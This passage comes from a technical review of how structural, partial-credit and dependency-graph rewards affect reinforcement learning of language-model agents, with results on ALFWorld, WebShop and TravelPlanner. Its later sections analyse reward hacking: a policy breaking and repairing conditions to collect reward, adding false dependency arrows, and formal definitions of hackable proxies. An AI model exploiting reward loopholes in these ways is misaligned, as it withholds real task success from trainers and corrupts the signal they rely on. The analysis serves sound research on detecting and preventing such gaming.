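With clipping, the agent can break something, fix it, and end up where it started with a net reward of 0.25 instead of the zero it would get without clipping. This happens because the limit cuts the single large loss by more than it cuts the recovery. The agent gains only when it spreads the recovery over several steps. If it repaired and verified c₁ in the same step, it would get −0.3 and +0.3, which cancel.

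Chen and colleagues clip the changes to keep the step rewards on a similar scale to the outcome reward, and they do not claim that the clipped reward leaves the best policy unchanged. They give a similar example, in which a chain of three conditions yields a net gain of 0.3. The theorem wouldn't cover the unclipped version either, because the changes add up to the final potential rather than to zero. A failed rollout therefore keeps credit for whatever it finished, which is the situation Grześ warns about.

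The team checked 57,600 rollouts from three training runs in ALFWorld, the household simulation, for signs that the policy had learned to exploit the loophole. Between 1.2% and 1.5% of them contained a condition that broke and was then repaired, and this share did not trend upwards during training. On average, clipping removed slightly more reward than it added. This is fairly good evidence that the policy did not break conditions in order to be rewarded for repairing them. However, the annotator skipped successful rollouts in these runs, so the check could only find the behaviour in failed ones.

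An earlier experiment by the same team produced a result closer to the bicycle example. It used a simpler potential based on milestones in the simulation. One version rewarded increases in the potential without penalising decreases. Between the first and second halves of training, rewarded events per episode rose from 8.6 to 17.3, while success fell from 17% to 14%. A version with only the penalties stayed near 3% success. The version with both rewards and penalties avoided these collapses.

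### Results in the household simulation

In ALFWorld, each object that the agent has to move gets its own chain of conditions: find it, pick it up, heat, cool or clean it if the task requires this, and put it in the right place. After 500 training steps, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 96.9% success on unseen games with DARS and 86.9% with GiGPO alone. The gap varied a lot along the way:

| Training step | GiGPO | DARS |
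|---|---|---|
| 100 | 67.7% | 77.9% |
| 150 | 86.5% | 91.6% |
| 200 | 90.2% | 91.0% |
| 300 | 84.6% | 90.1% |
| 400 | 86.3% | 93.4% |
| 500 | 86.9% | 96.9% |

GiGPO almost caught up at step 200, then lost about 5 points and never fully recovered. The final DARS model is 6.7 points ahead of GiGPO's best score in the table, not 10. Each column comes from one training run, so another pair of runs could show a smaller or larger gap. The team evaluated the models several times, but this measures variation from sampling, not from training. Peng and colleagues' subgoal method, which uses only the environment's rewards, reached 95.3% with a model of the same size, although in a different training setup.

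With a 7-billion-parameter model, DARS scored 98.6% on ALFWorld and GiGPO scored 98.1%. Chen and colleagues attribute the small difference to the benchmark, which leaves almost no room for improvement at that level. That is plausible, but it also means we can't use ALFWorld to test whether larger models benefit from dependency-weighted credit.

The team then varied λ, the rate at which a mistake reduces credit for the conditions that depend on it. At λ = 0, only the broken condition loses credit, while at λ = ∞, everything that depends on it also loses all credit.

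| Decay λ | Success, 1.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90.2% |
| 0.5 | 94.3% |
| 1 | 91.4% |
| ∞ | 84.2% |

A moderate discount did best, and cancelling all credit for dependent work (λ = ∞) was clearly worse than ignoring dependencies. One explanation is that work done after a mistake is often still useful. An agent that picks up the wrong mug but carries it to the right shelf has learned where the shelf is. Another is that the annotator makes mistakes, and under λ = ∞ one wrongly marked break cancels the credit for every later condition. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

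In a separate comparison with otherwise identical settings, changing λ from 0 to 1 raised success from 86.0% to 92.0% for the smaller model and from 95.2% to 98.6% for the larger one. These effects are surprisingly large, because the discount changes the rewards of only about 2% to 12% of rollouts. The rest contain no uncorrected mistake followed by work that depends on it. Success at λ = 0 also differed between the two experiments, at 86.0% in this one and 90.2% in the other. Some difference is expected, because they used different annotators, training lengths and rules for choosing the final model. Still, a gap of about 4 points at the same λ is a reason to put little weight on the 2.9 points between λ = 0.5 and λ = 1.

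### Does the shape of the graph matter?

ALFWorld is a poor test of the dependency graph because its conditions already form chains. WebShop, a shopping simulation, is a better test because the product type and the price limit are separate starting points, and requirements such as colour and size depend on them. If a shopper asks for a blue cable under 40 dollars and the agent picks a red one, the wrong colour doesn't affect whether the price limit is met.

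Chen and colleagues compared this graph with a chain that links the same conditions in the order the agent dealt with them. In the chain, a mistake discounts everything that came later. Both versions used the same annotation method and clipped changes at 0.3. The table below adds two other results for the same 1.5-billion-parameter model after 150 training steps. Success means buying exactly what the shopper asked for, and the task score gives partial credit.

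| Reward | Success | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| DARS with a sequential chain, clipped | 49.0% | 61.1% |
| DARS with the requirement graph, clipped | 63.2% | 79.5% |
| GiGPO alone | 65.9% | 84.9% |
| DARS with the requirement graph, unclipped | 67.7% | 85.8% |

The correct dependency graph scored 14.2 points higher than the incorrect one, a chain. But with clipping, even the correct graph did worse than no graph. Opening a suitable product can verify six of eight conditions at once, a change of 0.75, which clipping reduces to 0.3. Without clipping, DARS scored 1.8 points higher than GiGPO, though the team chose between these versions using the same 256 tasks on which it reports results. The comparison between the graph and the chain is therefore better evidence that false dependencies hurt performance than that true ones help.

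Before DARS, the team tried an even cruder reward, which did far worse. An annotator found the first mistake in each failed rollout, and the agent earned reward for all the steps before it, with no conditions or arrows. This raised ALFWorld success by 3.2 points but lowered the WebShop task score by 42, because the agent could earn reward by browsing correctly without buying anything. On a task that requires searching for answers, even the graph reward worked only alongside a separate reward for committing to an answer.

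Most of the other WebShop results suggest that DARS speeds up learning more than it improves final performance. In a run that added the graph rewards to the environment's own rewards, the small model's success rate after 150 steps was 5 points higher than that of the same model trained with GiGPO, but after 200 steps it was only 0.1 points higher. With DARS, a 7-billion-parameter model trained from the start for 250 steps met more of the shopper's requirements (a task score of 87.9% against 85.7%) but completed slightly fewer purchases correctly (a success rate of 76.2% against 77.3%).

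The best result for final success comes from a 7-billion-parameter model already trained with GiGPO for 600 steps. Another 250 steps with DARS raised its success rate from 84.3% to 88.5%. A control run instead gave the same starting model 250 more steps of GiGPO. In that comparison, GiGPO reached 86.8% and DARS 88.3%, so about two-thirds of the improvement came from training for longer. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, all of the improvement came from the extra training.

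### One score or many

A trainer could instead add up the annotator's marks and give each rollout a single score, which would be simpler and would work with plain GRPO. Chen and colleagues tested both approaches on mathematics problems solved without tools. One version rewarded each block of reasoning for the progress it made, and the other gave the whole answer one score based on its final potential. Both versions learned from the same kind of graphs and events, which were identical at 1.7 billion parameters.

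| Training | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.48% | 79.17% |
| One score per answer | 56.90% | 79.13% |
| Credit for each step | 58.23% | 79.50% |

The scores are averages over three competition benchmarks. Crediting each step beat the single score by 1.3 points for the smaller model, which is unlikely to be chance, and by 0.4 points for the larger one, which could easily be chance. The single score did no better than leaving the model alone. Where credit is placed therefore seems to matter, at least for the smaller model, but the total gain over leaving the model alone is under a point in both cases. Only 3.5% and 1.2% of the credited blocks lost credit, so these experiments hardly test what happens after a mistake.

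### How far to trust the annotator

DARS requires judging progress after a rollout instead of writing a good plan in advance. The annotator lists events, and a fixed program turns them into rewards, so a person can check why a step was rewarded. But the events are judgements by a language model whose input also includes whether the rollout succeeded and, for search and mathematics, the right answer.

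Six reviewers examined 54 annotations from ALFWorld, most of them chosen because they were difficult. They judged 34 fully correct, 12 slightly wrong and 8 seriously wrong. In a separate test, the same annotator marked 1,000 failed rollouts twice. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.84 for verified conditions, 0.68 for breaks and 0.59 for repairs. The method differs from counting milestones in its use of breaks and repairs, which are the least reliable labels.

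The wording of the annotator's instructions also matters. With the first version, the annotator gave a nearly perfect potential to 12% of failed rollouts in a test set. It credited the agent for moving one pillow when the task asked for two, or for handling a mug when the task asked for a cup. Instructions to count the objects and check their identity reduced that share to 2%.

A small model can serve as the annotator. An 8-billion-parameter model trained to imitate the original annotator led to a peak success rate of 92.2% in ALFWorld, compared with 89.1% for the original, and the team treats the difference as noise. Annotation is also inexpensive, at about 40 dollars for a 200-step run with the small policy. The harder requirement is a task that breaks down into conditions with known dependencies. The Lisbon trip does so quite well, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge that open-ended tasks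 may not.

### Crediting the steps that fed the answer

A graph recorded during execution can also show which steps the final answer used. *DAGent* (Liu, Sun and Tan, 2026) uses a graph this way for research questions that need many searches. An orchestrator adds a few subtasks to the graph at a time, and other copies of the model, the executors, carry them out and report an answer, their confidence and any remaining doubts. The orchestrator marks each result as a success, uncertain or not found before deciding what to add next. It can retry a subtask twice if the result is weak. Subtasks are never deleted or reconnected once they are in the graph, so the arrows into each one show which reports it received.

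The system also provides some of the most direct evidence against judging plans before execution. Liu and colleagues built a version that writes the whole plan first and adds to it when results are inadequate. With a 32-billion-parameter model and no reinforcement learning, this version's accuracy on three benchmarks was 4.0 to 5.3 percentage points lower than the full system's, and it used 18% to 40% more tokens. A version that could not change its initial plan scored 10 to 14 points lower. In the full system, more than half of the completed subtasks on BrowseComp-Plus, the hardest of the benchmarks, ended with uncertain findings or none. The right graph therefore depends heavily on what the searches return, which a planner can hardly foresee.

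For training, the team starts from an outcome reward R of 1 or 0 and divides the credit according to the graph:

reward of an executor = R if the answer depends on its subtask, directly or through others, and αR if it does not

The team sets α to 0.5. For example, two attempts at the same question might have four subtasks each. One attempt succeeds with an answer that uses three of its subtasks, and the other fails. The eight rewards are 1, 1, 1, 0.5 and four zeros, which gives advantages of +1.21 for the three subtasks that the answer used, +0.13 for the unused one, and −0.94 for those in the failed attempt. Plain GRPO would give every subtask in the successful attempt an advantage of +1, whether or not the answer used it.

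If α were 0, the unused subtask would get −0.77, the same as every subtask in the failed attempt. That seems too harsh, because a search that rules out a wrong lead is often worth making even if its result never reaches the answer. The experiments agree. The average share of correct answers over the three benchmarks, for an 8-billion-parameter model, was:

| Credit for unused subtasks (α) | Penalty for invalid plans | Correct answers |
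|---|---|---|
| 0 | Yes | 51.5% |
| 0.25 | Yes | 55.0% |
| 0.5 | Yes | 56.2% |
| 0.75 | Yes | 54.8% |
| 1 | Yes | 54.3% |
| 0.5 | No | 55.1% |
| 1 | No | 53.3% |

The full method beat the outcome-only baseline in the last row by 3.0 points. The team trained both three times, so this comparison is more reliable than the single-run comparisons for DARS. The other rows come from one run each, and the full method's results varied by 1 to 1.5 points between runs on each benchmark, so the order of the middle rows is uncertain.

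The method differs from DARS in how it treats failure. If R is 0, every executor gets 0, so the executors learn nothing from a group in which every attempt fails. The graph only changes how they share the credit for a success. The penalty for invalid plans, which applies to the orchestrator, also covers failed attempts. Each turn that breaks a rule, for example by leaving a result unmarked or repeating a search, subtracts 0.3, up to a limit of 1.5. A correct answer therefore earns 0.1 with three such turns, which is still more than a failure with no violations earns, but −0.2 with four, which is less.

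### Why add a false dependency?

Any reward based on a graph could lead the model to draw the graph differently. In *DAGent*, a subtask earns full credit if the answer depends on it, so the model might connect every search to the answer. Liu and colleagues give three reasons why doing so does not benefit the model.

First, only the orchestrator draws arrows, and its reward depends on the final answer and the rules, not on how many subtasks the answer uses. Connecting more subtasks would give the executors more reward, but GRPO compares each executor's reward with the group's average. If every subtask were connected, they would all earn R and the graph would make no difference. Second, a subtask receives the reports of everything it directly depends on, so a false arrow adds irrelevant text to its context and may lead to a worse answer.

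The first argument is stronger because it removes the incentive instead of relying on a deterrent that might be weak. It could still fail, since the same network plays both roles and training it for one may affect the other. The second argument is uncertain for the final step, where an extra report may have no effect on a capable model.

The third reason comes from the training results. On BrowseComp-Plus, the average graph shrank from 12.2 subtasks to 10.3, and the unused share fell from 25% to 16%. Liu and colleagues point out that false arrows would have pushed the unused share towards zero. A fall to 16% could still reflect some false arrows, especially since the share fell only to 21% with plain GRPO. But multiplying the averages suggests that the number of connected subtasks fell from about 9.2 to 8.7, so the model seems to have dropped useless searches rather than attached them to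 the answer. Counting the arrows would test this more directly.

Even without false arrows, the graph shows only that a report could have affected the answer, not that it did. Liu and colleagues call this link a proxy for contribution, since measuring the true contribution would require rerunning the later subtasks without the report. They also trained only briefly, making 21 updates to a small set of weights added to one 8-billion-parameter model, which left little time for the policy to find a loophole in the reward.

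## Do structural and partial rewards raise final success?

Experiments support each of the four views, but many of those experiments changed the prompt, the data or the training schedule along with the reward. Since 2025, several teams have run fairer tests that train the same model on the same tasks and change only the reward. In these tests, extra rewards helped a lot when the model almost never succeeded at the start. When it already succeeded fairly often, they usually added a few points at most, and sometimes nothing.

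### Partial credit for a travel plan

The most detailed comparisons use *TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark much like the Lisbon example. It contains 1,225 requests for trips of three, five or seven days. An agent searches for flights, hotels, restaurants and attractions in a fixed database of about four million records, then writes an itinerary. A program checks the itinerary against eight commonsense constraints, such as not repeating a restaurant and respecting a hotel's minimum stay. It also checks the request's hard constraints, which can cover budget, room type, room rules, cuisine and transport. An itinerary passes only if it meets every constraint. When the benchmark came out, GPT-4 passed on 0.6% of requests.

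Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Planner-R1*, turned these checks into a reward with several levels:

r = valid × (λ₁·C + λ₂·H + λ₃·C_all + λ₄·H_all + λ₅·pass)

Here "valid" is 1 if the itinerary follows a required layout (the schema) and 0 otherwise. C and H are the shares of commonsense and hard constraints that the itinerary meets. C_all and H_all are 1 only if it meets every constraint in that category, and "pass" is 1 only if it meets every constraint in both. The dense reward sets every weight λ to 1. The category-level reward drops the first two terms, and the final-pass reward keeps only the last. Zhu and colleagues state that all three have the same best policy and should differ only in how easily a model learns from them.

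Suppose the Lisbon request also asks for a private room. An itinerary that meets every commonsense constraint and includes a private room, but costs 950 euros, earns 1 + 0.5 + 1 = 2.5 out of 5 under the dense reward. It earns 1 out of 3 under the category-level reward and 0 under the final-pass reward.

None of these reward terms depends on the arrows in a plan graph. An agent can gather its information in any order and still earn full reward if the finished trip meets the constraints. The results are therefore evidence about partial credit in general, and only indirect evidence about rewards for correct dependencies. Chen and colleagues did vary the dependencies when they compared a requirement graph with a chain. Hussain and colleagues rewarded the shape of the graph in their staged training, but they also changed the training schedule.

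### Two studies of the same benchmark

Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters on 180 requests, using eight rollouts per request and 500 updates. They ran every setting five times. The table shows the average share of test requests that passed, with 95% confidence intervals. The curriculum starts with the dense reward, moves to the category-level reward and ends with the final-pass reward.

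| Reward | 8 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Dense | 39.9% ± 4.3 | 42.3% ± 8.0 |
| Category-level | 13.3% ± 23.2 | 44.1% ± 9.4 |
| Final pass only | 0.0% ± 0.0 | 44.3% ± 14.1 |
| Curriculum | 27.1% ± 12.6 | 47.0% ± 6.9 |

The smaller model's success depended heavily on the reward. Zhu and colleagues report that all five final-pass runs collapsed, but these runs probably never began to learn, since the model delivered no itineraries in the test either before or after training. Three of the five category-level runs also collapsed. If those three scored close to zero, the other two averaged about 33%, which is not far below the score with the dense reward.

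For the larger model, the intervals are too wide to rank the rewards. Its trips met more of the hard constraints with the dense reward than with the final-pass reward (74.2% against 60.8%, though the second figure has an interval of ±16.6), but the share of trips that passed was no higher. With longer training on the dense reward, the 8-billion-parameter model reached 56.4% and the 32-billion-parameter model 56.9%. The team didn't extend the runs with other rewards, so we don't know whether the larger model would have reached the same level without partial credit.

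Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, found much smaller differences. They first taught Qwen2.5 models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters to imitate 1,198 successful attempts by a far larger model. They then applied GRPO to 1,000 new requests, using the same five reward terms:

| Reward | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
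| Imitation only | 6.9% | 12.2% | 19.7% |
| Dense | 33.1% | 47.0% | 62.8% |
| Category-level | 30.1% | 48.2% | 58.9% |
| Final pass only | 33.8% | 46.6% | 60.9% |
| Curriculum | 34.9% | 49.9% | 57.0% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that a final-pass reward alone is suboptimal because it was not the best at any model size. They recommend the curriculum for small models and the dense reward for the 7-billion-parameter one. Their results give little support for these conclusions. The dense reward's score minus the final-pass reward's was −0.7, 0.4 and 1.9 points at the three sizes, but two equally good models can differ by about 4 points by chance on 1,000 test requests. Scores also vary between training runs, and Wu and colleagues give only one result per setting. Zhu and colleagues' interval for the 8-billion-parameter model with dense reward implies that single runs typically landed three to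 five points from their average. Even if all four rewards were equally good, the final-pass reward would miss first place at all three sizes 42% of the time, since (3/4)³ ≈ 0.42.

The largest gap between rewards is at 7 billion parameters, where the curriculum scored 5.8 points below the dense reward. This gap might be real, but confirming it would take repeated runs. The clearest result in the table is that the final-pass reward, which gives no partial credit, at least tripled the success rate at every model size.

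These small models are now far better at TravelPlanner than general models not trained on it. Zhu and colleagues measured 21.2% for GPT-5, and Wu and colleagues measured 11.8% for Kimi-K2.5, a model with about a trillion parameters. A system that passes the constraints to a conventional solver had already reached 93.9%, so these experiments test whether a model can learn to do the planning itself.

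### How often the model succeeds before training

The two studies seem to conflict, since the final-pass reward was useless for an 8-billion-parameter model in one and worked for a 1.5-billion-parameter model in the other. The likely explanation is that the second model could already do some of the tasks. If a model succeeds with probability p, a group of eight rollouts contains at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − p)⁸:

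| Model | Success before reinforcement learning | Groups of eight with any success, at most | Success after final-pass reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 0.0% | about 0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 0.6% | 5% | 44.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion, after imitation | 6.9% | 44% | 33.8% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion, after imitation | 12.2% | 65% | 46.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion, after imitation | 19.7% | 83% | 60.9% |

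The third column is an upper limit because successes tend to cluster on the easier requests, which leaves more of the other groups with no successes.

The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had almost nothing to learn from under the final-pass reward. The dense reward gave it credit for any itinerary that had the right layout and met at least one constraint. The model must have written some of these during training, when its outputs are more random than in the test, because otherwise the dense reward would also have been zero.

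Results for the 32-billion-parameter model suggest that a few early successes can be enough for learning. Each update covered 16 requests, so up to about half of the early updates included a successful trip, and GRPO strongly reinforces rare successes. How soon a run began to improve rapidly may have depended on luck, which would fit the wide interval for that setting.

Neither team tested this explanation by varying the starting point, and the studies differ in other ways. Wu and colleagues used more requests and a different family of models. Their agent also wrote its itinerary in ordinary prose, which a second model converted into the required layout. Zhu and colleagues' models had to learn the layout before they could receive any reward. A direct test would be to put Zhu and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model through the imitation stage, then train it on the final-pass reward.

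If the benefit of partial credit depends on how often a model succeeds before training, partial credit should help the strongest models least. *TREK* (2026), a newer travel-planning benchmark, reports that in July 2026 GPT-5.6 wrote fully feasible plans for 46.2% of the solvable requests, while the median model did so for 6.6%. At those rates, up to 99% of groups of eight attempts would contain a success for GPT-5.6, and up to 42% for the median model. None of the training experiments here uses a model as capable as GPT-5.6, so this remains a prediction.

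### Starting from zero

Two experiments come closer to testing what happens when a model never succeeds, and they show that the source of the partial credit matters. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, used puzzles in which a model must program a factory that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. Their 4-billion-parameter model solved none of the puzzles, even with 128 attempts at each. Training with GRPO and a pass-or-fail reward brought no improvement. Rewarding the share of test cases passed raised scores for about 100 updates, but they then stalled, with fewer than 0.01% of programs passing every test.

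The team then used partial credit only as a warm-up before switching to the pass-or-fail reward. For about 450 more updates, fewer than 1% of programs passed, and then success rose abruptly to nearly 100%. This is the best evidence that partial credit can raise final success, because each reward had failed on its own. It also suggests that partial credit should stop once the model has begun to succeed.

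*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) reports the opposite result for a different kind of dense reward. A 1.5-billion-parameter model had to find a path through a graph with ten branches of ten nodes each, and at first it never succeeded. The dense-reward methods scored each step by sampling continuations from it and counting how many succeeded. None did, so every step scored zero and the dense rewards provided no more signal than the outcome reward. On smaller graphs, where the model initially succeeded about 20% of the time, all the methods worked, including the plain outcome reward.

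Sun and colleagues' test cases gave credit to programs that failed overall, which a score based on later success can't do. Prakash and Buvanesh also took the step scores from stronger models that solved 65% and 85% of the hard graphs. At least half of the steps then got non-zero scores, but the trained model still failed and often filled its answers with repeated characters.

Adding easier graphs, with five branches of five nodes, and keeping the outcome reward did work. The easier tasks had to require the same skill. When the added graphs had only two branches, the model learned to check two branches and stop, which didn't help it on graphs with ten.

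Wu and colleagues' data on difficulty fit this result. Their 3-billion-parameter model reached 49.9% after training on a mixture of easy, medium and hard requests, 45.3% after training on easy requests alone and 25.9% on hard requests alone. All three runs used the curriculum, which gives dense rewards for the first two of five passes through the data, but this partial credit did not make up for the lack of easier requests in the hard-only run.

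*Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports a similar contrast for models that solve puzzles by generating video. With a pass-or-fail reward, success on mazes rose from 66.1% to 72.9% over 1,000 updates. On FlowFree, a puzzle in which the player joins matching dots, success went from 2.4% to 2.5%.

### When the model already succeeds sometimes

The most careful null result comes from programming. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, compared a reward for passing every test with a reward equal to the share of tests passed. They held all other settings constant for 768 updates. One comparison used RLOO, a relative of GRPO that doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation. The share of programs that passed every test was:

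| Model and method | Reward for passing every test | Reward for share of tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% |

In the first comparison, partial credit sped up early learning, but the advantage faded. It also helped the model solve few new problems. Of 3,521 training problems, the model trained with partial credit solved 45 that the other model missed, and missed 52 that the other solved. Switching to the pass-or-fail reward a third of the way through gave 40.6%, no better than using that reward throughout. The same two-stage method had greatly improved Sun and colleagues' results, where the model started from zero.

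Li, Liu and colleagues argue that the share of tests passed is a poor measure of how close a program is to being right. A crude shortcut can pass most tests, while a nearly correct program can fail many because of one small error. When no program in a group passes every test, the updates from the partly correct ones point in different directions and tend to cancel out. The researchers ruled out the possibility that partial credit was simply too rare to matter, since 77.5% of the groups with any training signal contained at least three different scores.

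A dense reward can misrank travel plans in the same way. One Lisbon itinerary might miss only the budget, but be built around a hotel so expensive that fixing it would take a new plan. Another might break three constraints because of a single wrong date. The reward scores the first higher, although the second is closer to meeting every constraint.

Where in the rollout the credit goes can matter more than how much partial credit there is. Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ProCredit*, trained agents in AppWorld, a simulation in which an agent completes a user's requests across several apps. A list of automatic checks on the final state decides whether it has succeeded. One version of the reward added half the share of checks passed to the score of the whole rollout. Another also reran the checks after every turn and gave extra credit to the turns that made progress. The averages over three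 runs, on tasks with familiar apps, were:

| Reward | 4 billion | 9 billion | 35 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only, GRPO | 66.32% | 72.79% | 75.00% |
| Outcome only, best of four methods | 67.46% | 76.96% | 78.45% |
| Progress added to the rollout's score | 65.40% | 74.78% | 76.41% |
| Progress credited to each turn as well | 71.53% | 78.15% | 78.65% |

Adding progress to the total reward made no consistent difference, as in the programming study. Rewarding progress turn by turn beat GRPO by 3.7 to 5.4 points, which supports the fourth view more than it supports partial credit itself. However, the turn-by-turn reward's lead over the best outcome-only method fell from 4.1 points with the smallest model to 0.2 with the largest, so a better training algorithm could provide most of the same benefit. The untrained models already succeeded on 18% to 37% of these tasks. In a second environment,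 the turn-by-turn reward beat GRPO by 2.4 to 3.6 points, but this is a difference of less than one task because the test had only 21.

Some results do not fit the pattern. In *FLARE* (2026), adding a judge model's scores for each step improved coding agents on all four benchmarks, although agents trained on outcomes alone already averaged 37.8%. A decent starting rate also doesn't guarantee that outcome rewards will work. In *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair* (2026), a model went from 48.0% correct repairs to 47.5% after further training on a pass-or-fail reward, and fewer of its repairs compiled.

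An extra reward can also lower success. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) compares two ways of scoring steps in ALFWorld, the household simulation. GRPO alone reached 32.0% success. Adding a rule that rewarded any action with an effect lowered this to 11.7%, while adding scores from a learned model raised it to 71.1%. Each figure comes from one run, but the gaps are large. Both extra rewards were dense, so the difference between their results must come from what they rewarded.

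### The cost of denser rewards

Comparing rewards at an equal number of updates favours those that need more compute, because the extra compute is not counted. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, counted it in 1,668 training runs on six small models, mainly on mathematics problems. To compute their main dense reward, they sampled four continuations from each of five points in a solution, then credited each segment with the change in the success rate.

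With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this dense reward led the outcome reward by 1.5 points after the same number of updates. But the continuations used 91% of all the generated text. With the same amount of generated text, the outcome reward allowed 584 updates and the dense reward only 50, and the dense reward finished 14.3 points behind. At equal training time, it was still 7.8 points behind. Sampling one continuation instead of four reduced that gap to 2.2 points.

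This objection barely applies to the TravelPlanner rewards, because the partial scores come from the same checks that decide final success. It applies more to Luo and colleagues' graph rewards, which nearly doubled the time per update. With the same training time, their outcome-only model might have closed part of the accuracy gap.

Singh and colleagues improved accuracy more by choosing which problems to train on. Before each update, a small predictor estimated the model's chance of solving each candidate problem, and training mostly used problems with estimates closest to 50%. With the same amount of generated text, accuracy rose by 1.7 points for a 0.6-billion-parameter model and 0.8 for the 1.5-billion-parameter one. Even these gains are modest, since doubling the initial learning rate with the ordinary outcome reward came within half a point of them.

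### Transfer to other tasks

A reward tailored to one task could raise success there and make the model worse at others. Wu and colleagues tested their travel planners on seven sets of factual questions, with a search engine as the only tool. The average scores were:

| Training on TravelPlanner | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 11.5% | 30.7% | 41.9% |
| Dense | 24.3% | 31.6% | 36.7% |
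| Category-level | 25.6% | 34.2% | 42.9% |
| Final pass only | 21.8% | 31.6% | 38.7% |
| Curriculum | 16.9% | 35.0% | 41.1% |

At 7 billion parameters, the model trained with the dense reward was the best at travel planning but the worst at question answering. Wu and colleagues say overly dense rewards made the model overfit to the travel task. Its score fell on all seven question sets, so the drop is unlikely to be due to the choice of questions, although one set accounts for almost half of the drop in the average. But even the final-pass reward, the least dense, lowered the score by 3.2 points. At the two smaller sizes, the dense reward did at least as well as the final-pass reward and better than imitation alone. Each setting was run only once, so the evidence is still too weak to justify avoiding dense rewards, though it is a reason to test planners on other tasks.

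Zhu and colleagues report better transfer for their models trained on the dense reward. After 2,000 updates, the 32-billion-parameter model improved from 11.3% to 19.5% on a separate trip-planning test and from 28.0% to 33.9% on τ-bench, which simulates customer service with tools. These tasks resemble TravelPlanner more than factual questions do. Their baseline is also lower, because these models had no imitation stage. Wu and colleagues' dense reward also appears to improve transfer when compared with the untrained model, which scored 18.1% on the factual questions.

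Longer training lowered some scores even on similar tasks. Between 2,000 and 3,000 updates, Zhu and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model fell from 14.0% to 10.7% on trip planning and from 23.2% to 20.1% on calendar scheduling. Both later scores were below those of the untrained model. Over the same period, its τ-bench score rose from 12.1% to 15.1%.

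## Can a planner earn structural reward without doing the task?

A planner could learn to earn structural reward by writing tidy plans or running sensible searches without ever delivering a trip. *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes a similar failure. Its agent was supposed to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride to a goal. The agent learned to balance, but it rode in circles, repeatedly collecting the reward for moving towards the goal without arriving.

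For a planner, this failure means that the average structural reward rises over some stretch of training while the share of successful tasks stalls or falls. A fall is much better evidence than a stall. In Sun and colleagues' programming experiment, for example, partial scores rose during the warm-up while almost no program passed every test. This fits the definition, yet the warm-up prepared the model for its later success. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that a definition should also set a threshold for the true reward, because a policy can fall short of the best result without hacking the reward. Some suspected cases can't be checked. Wei and colleagues link the unstable training of their 0.6-billion-parameter planner to reward hacking, but they report no results for it after GRPO.

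A planner's scores on parts of a task can also rise without its overall success rate rising, even when it isn't gaming the checks. In Wu and colleagues' travel experiments, 89.8% of the 7-billion-parameter model's trips met every commonsense constraint under the category-level reward, compared with 78.3% under the final-pass reward. But slightly fewer trips passed overall (58.9% against 60.9%), because fewer met all the hard constraints. The 2-point difference could be chance, and nothing suggests that the model was gaming the checks. A trainer who tracked only the commonsense score would have seen a large improvement even though the overall pass rate did not rise.

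### When a proxy is safe to optimise

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when a trainer can raise a proxy reward without any risk of lowering the true one. Let J_S(π) be the expected structural reward of a policy π, and J_T(π) its success rate. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ with

J_S(π′) > J_S(π) and J_T(π′) < J_T(π)

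and unhackable if there are none. In other words, a proxy is unhackable if no switch between policies can raise it and lower the true reward.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the owner rewards only the attic, the rewards are hackable, because the robot earns more by cleaning the attic than by cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would prefer the other two. If the owner rewards the attic and the bedroom, the robot can never earn more for a result the owner likes less. Leaving rooms out is safe here as long as the unrewarded rooms together are worth no more than any single rewarded room.

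Even this case is safe only if the robot always makes the same choice. Suppose one robot always cleans only the kitchen, and another cleans the attic on a random half of days. The kitchen robot earns 0 under the owner's reward and is worth 1, while the attic robot earns 0.5 and is worth 0.5, so the reward favours the worse robot.

The general argument uses the same idea. Suppose one policy is best on both structure and success, another is worst on both, and the scores are rescaled so that these policies get 1 and 0. Suppose a third policy scores 0.9 on structure and 0.6 on success. A policy that behaves like the best one 75% of the time and like the worst one otherwise scores 0.75 on both. The third policy scores higher than this mixture on structure but lower on success. A suitable mixture exists whenever a policy's two scores differ, so the rewards are unhackable only if the scores agree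 for every policy. Skalse and colleagues similarly prove that, over all policies that depend only on the current state, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them is constant.

This rules out a guarantee for any reward that covers only some components of success, and even for Zhu and colleagues' dense travel reward, which includes the final pass. A policy that always writes the well-formed 950-euro Lisbon trip never succeeds but earns 2.5 out of 5, while a policy that succeeds 40% of the time and otherwise writes unreadable output earns an average of 2. Zhu and colleagues' rewards have the same best policy but can rank worse policies differently, and those include a model still in training.

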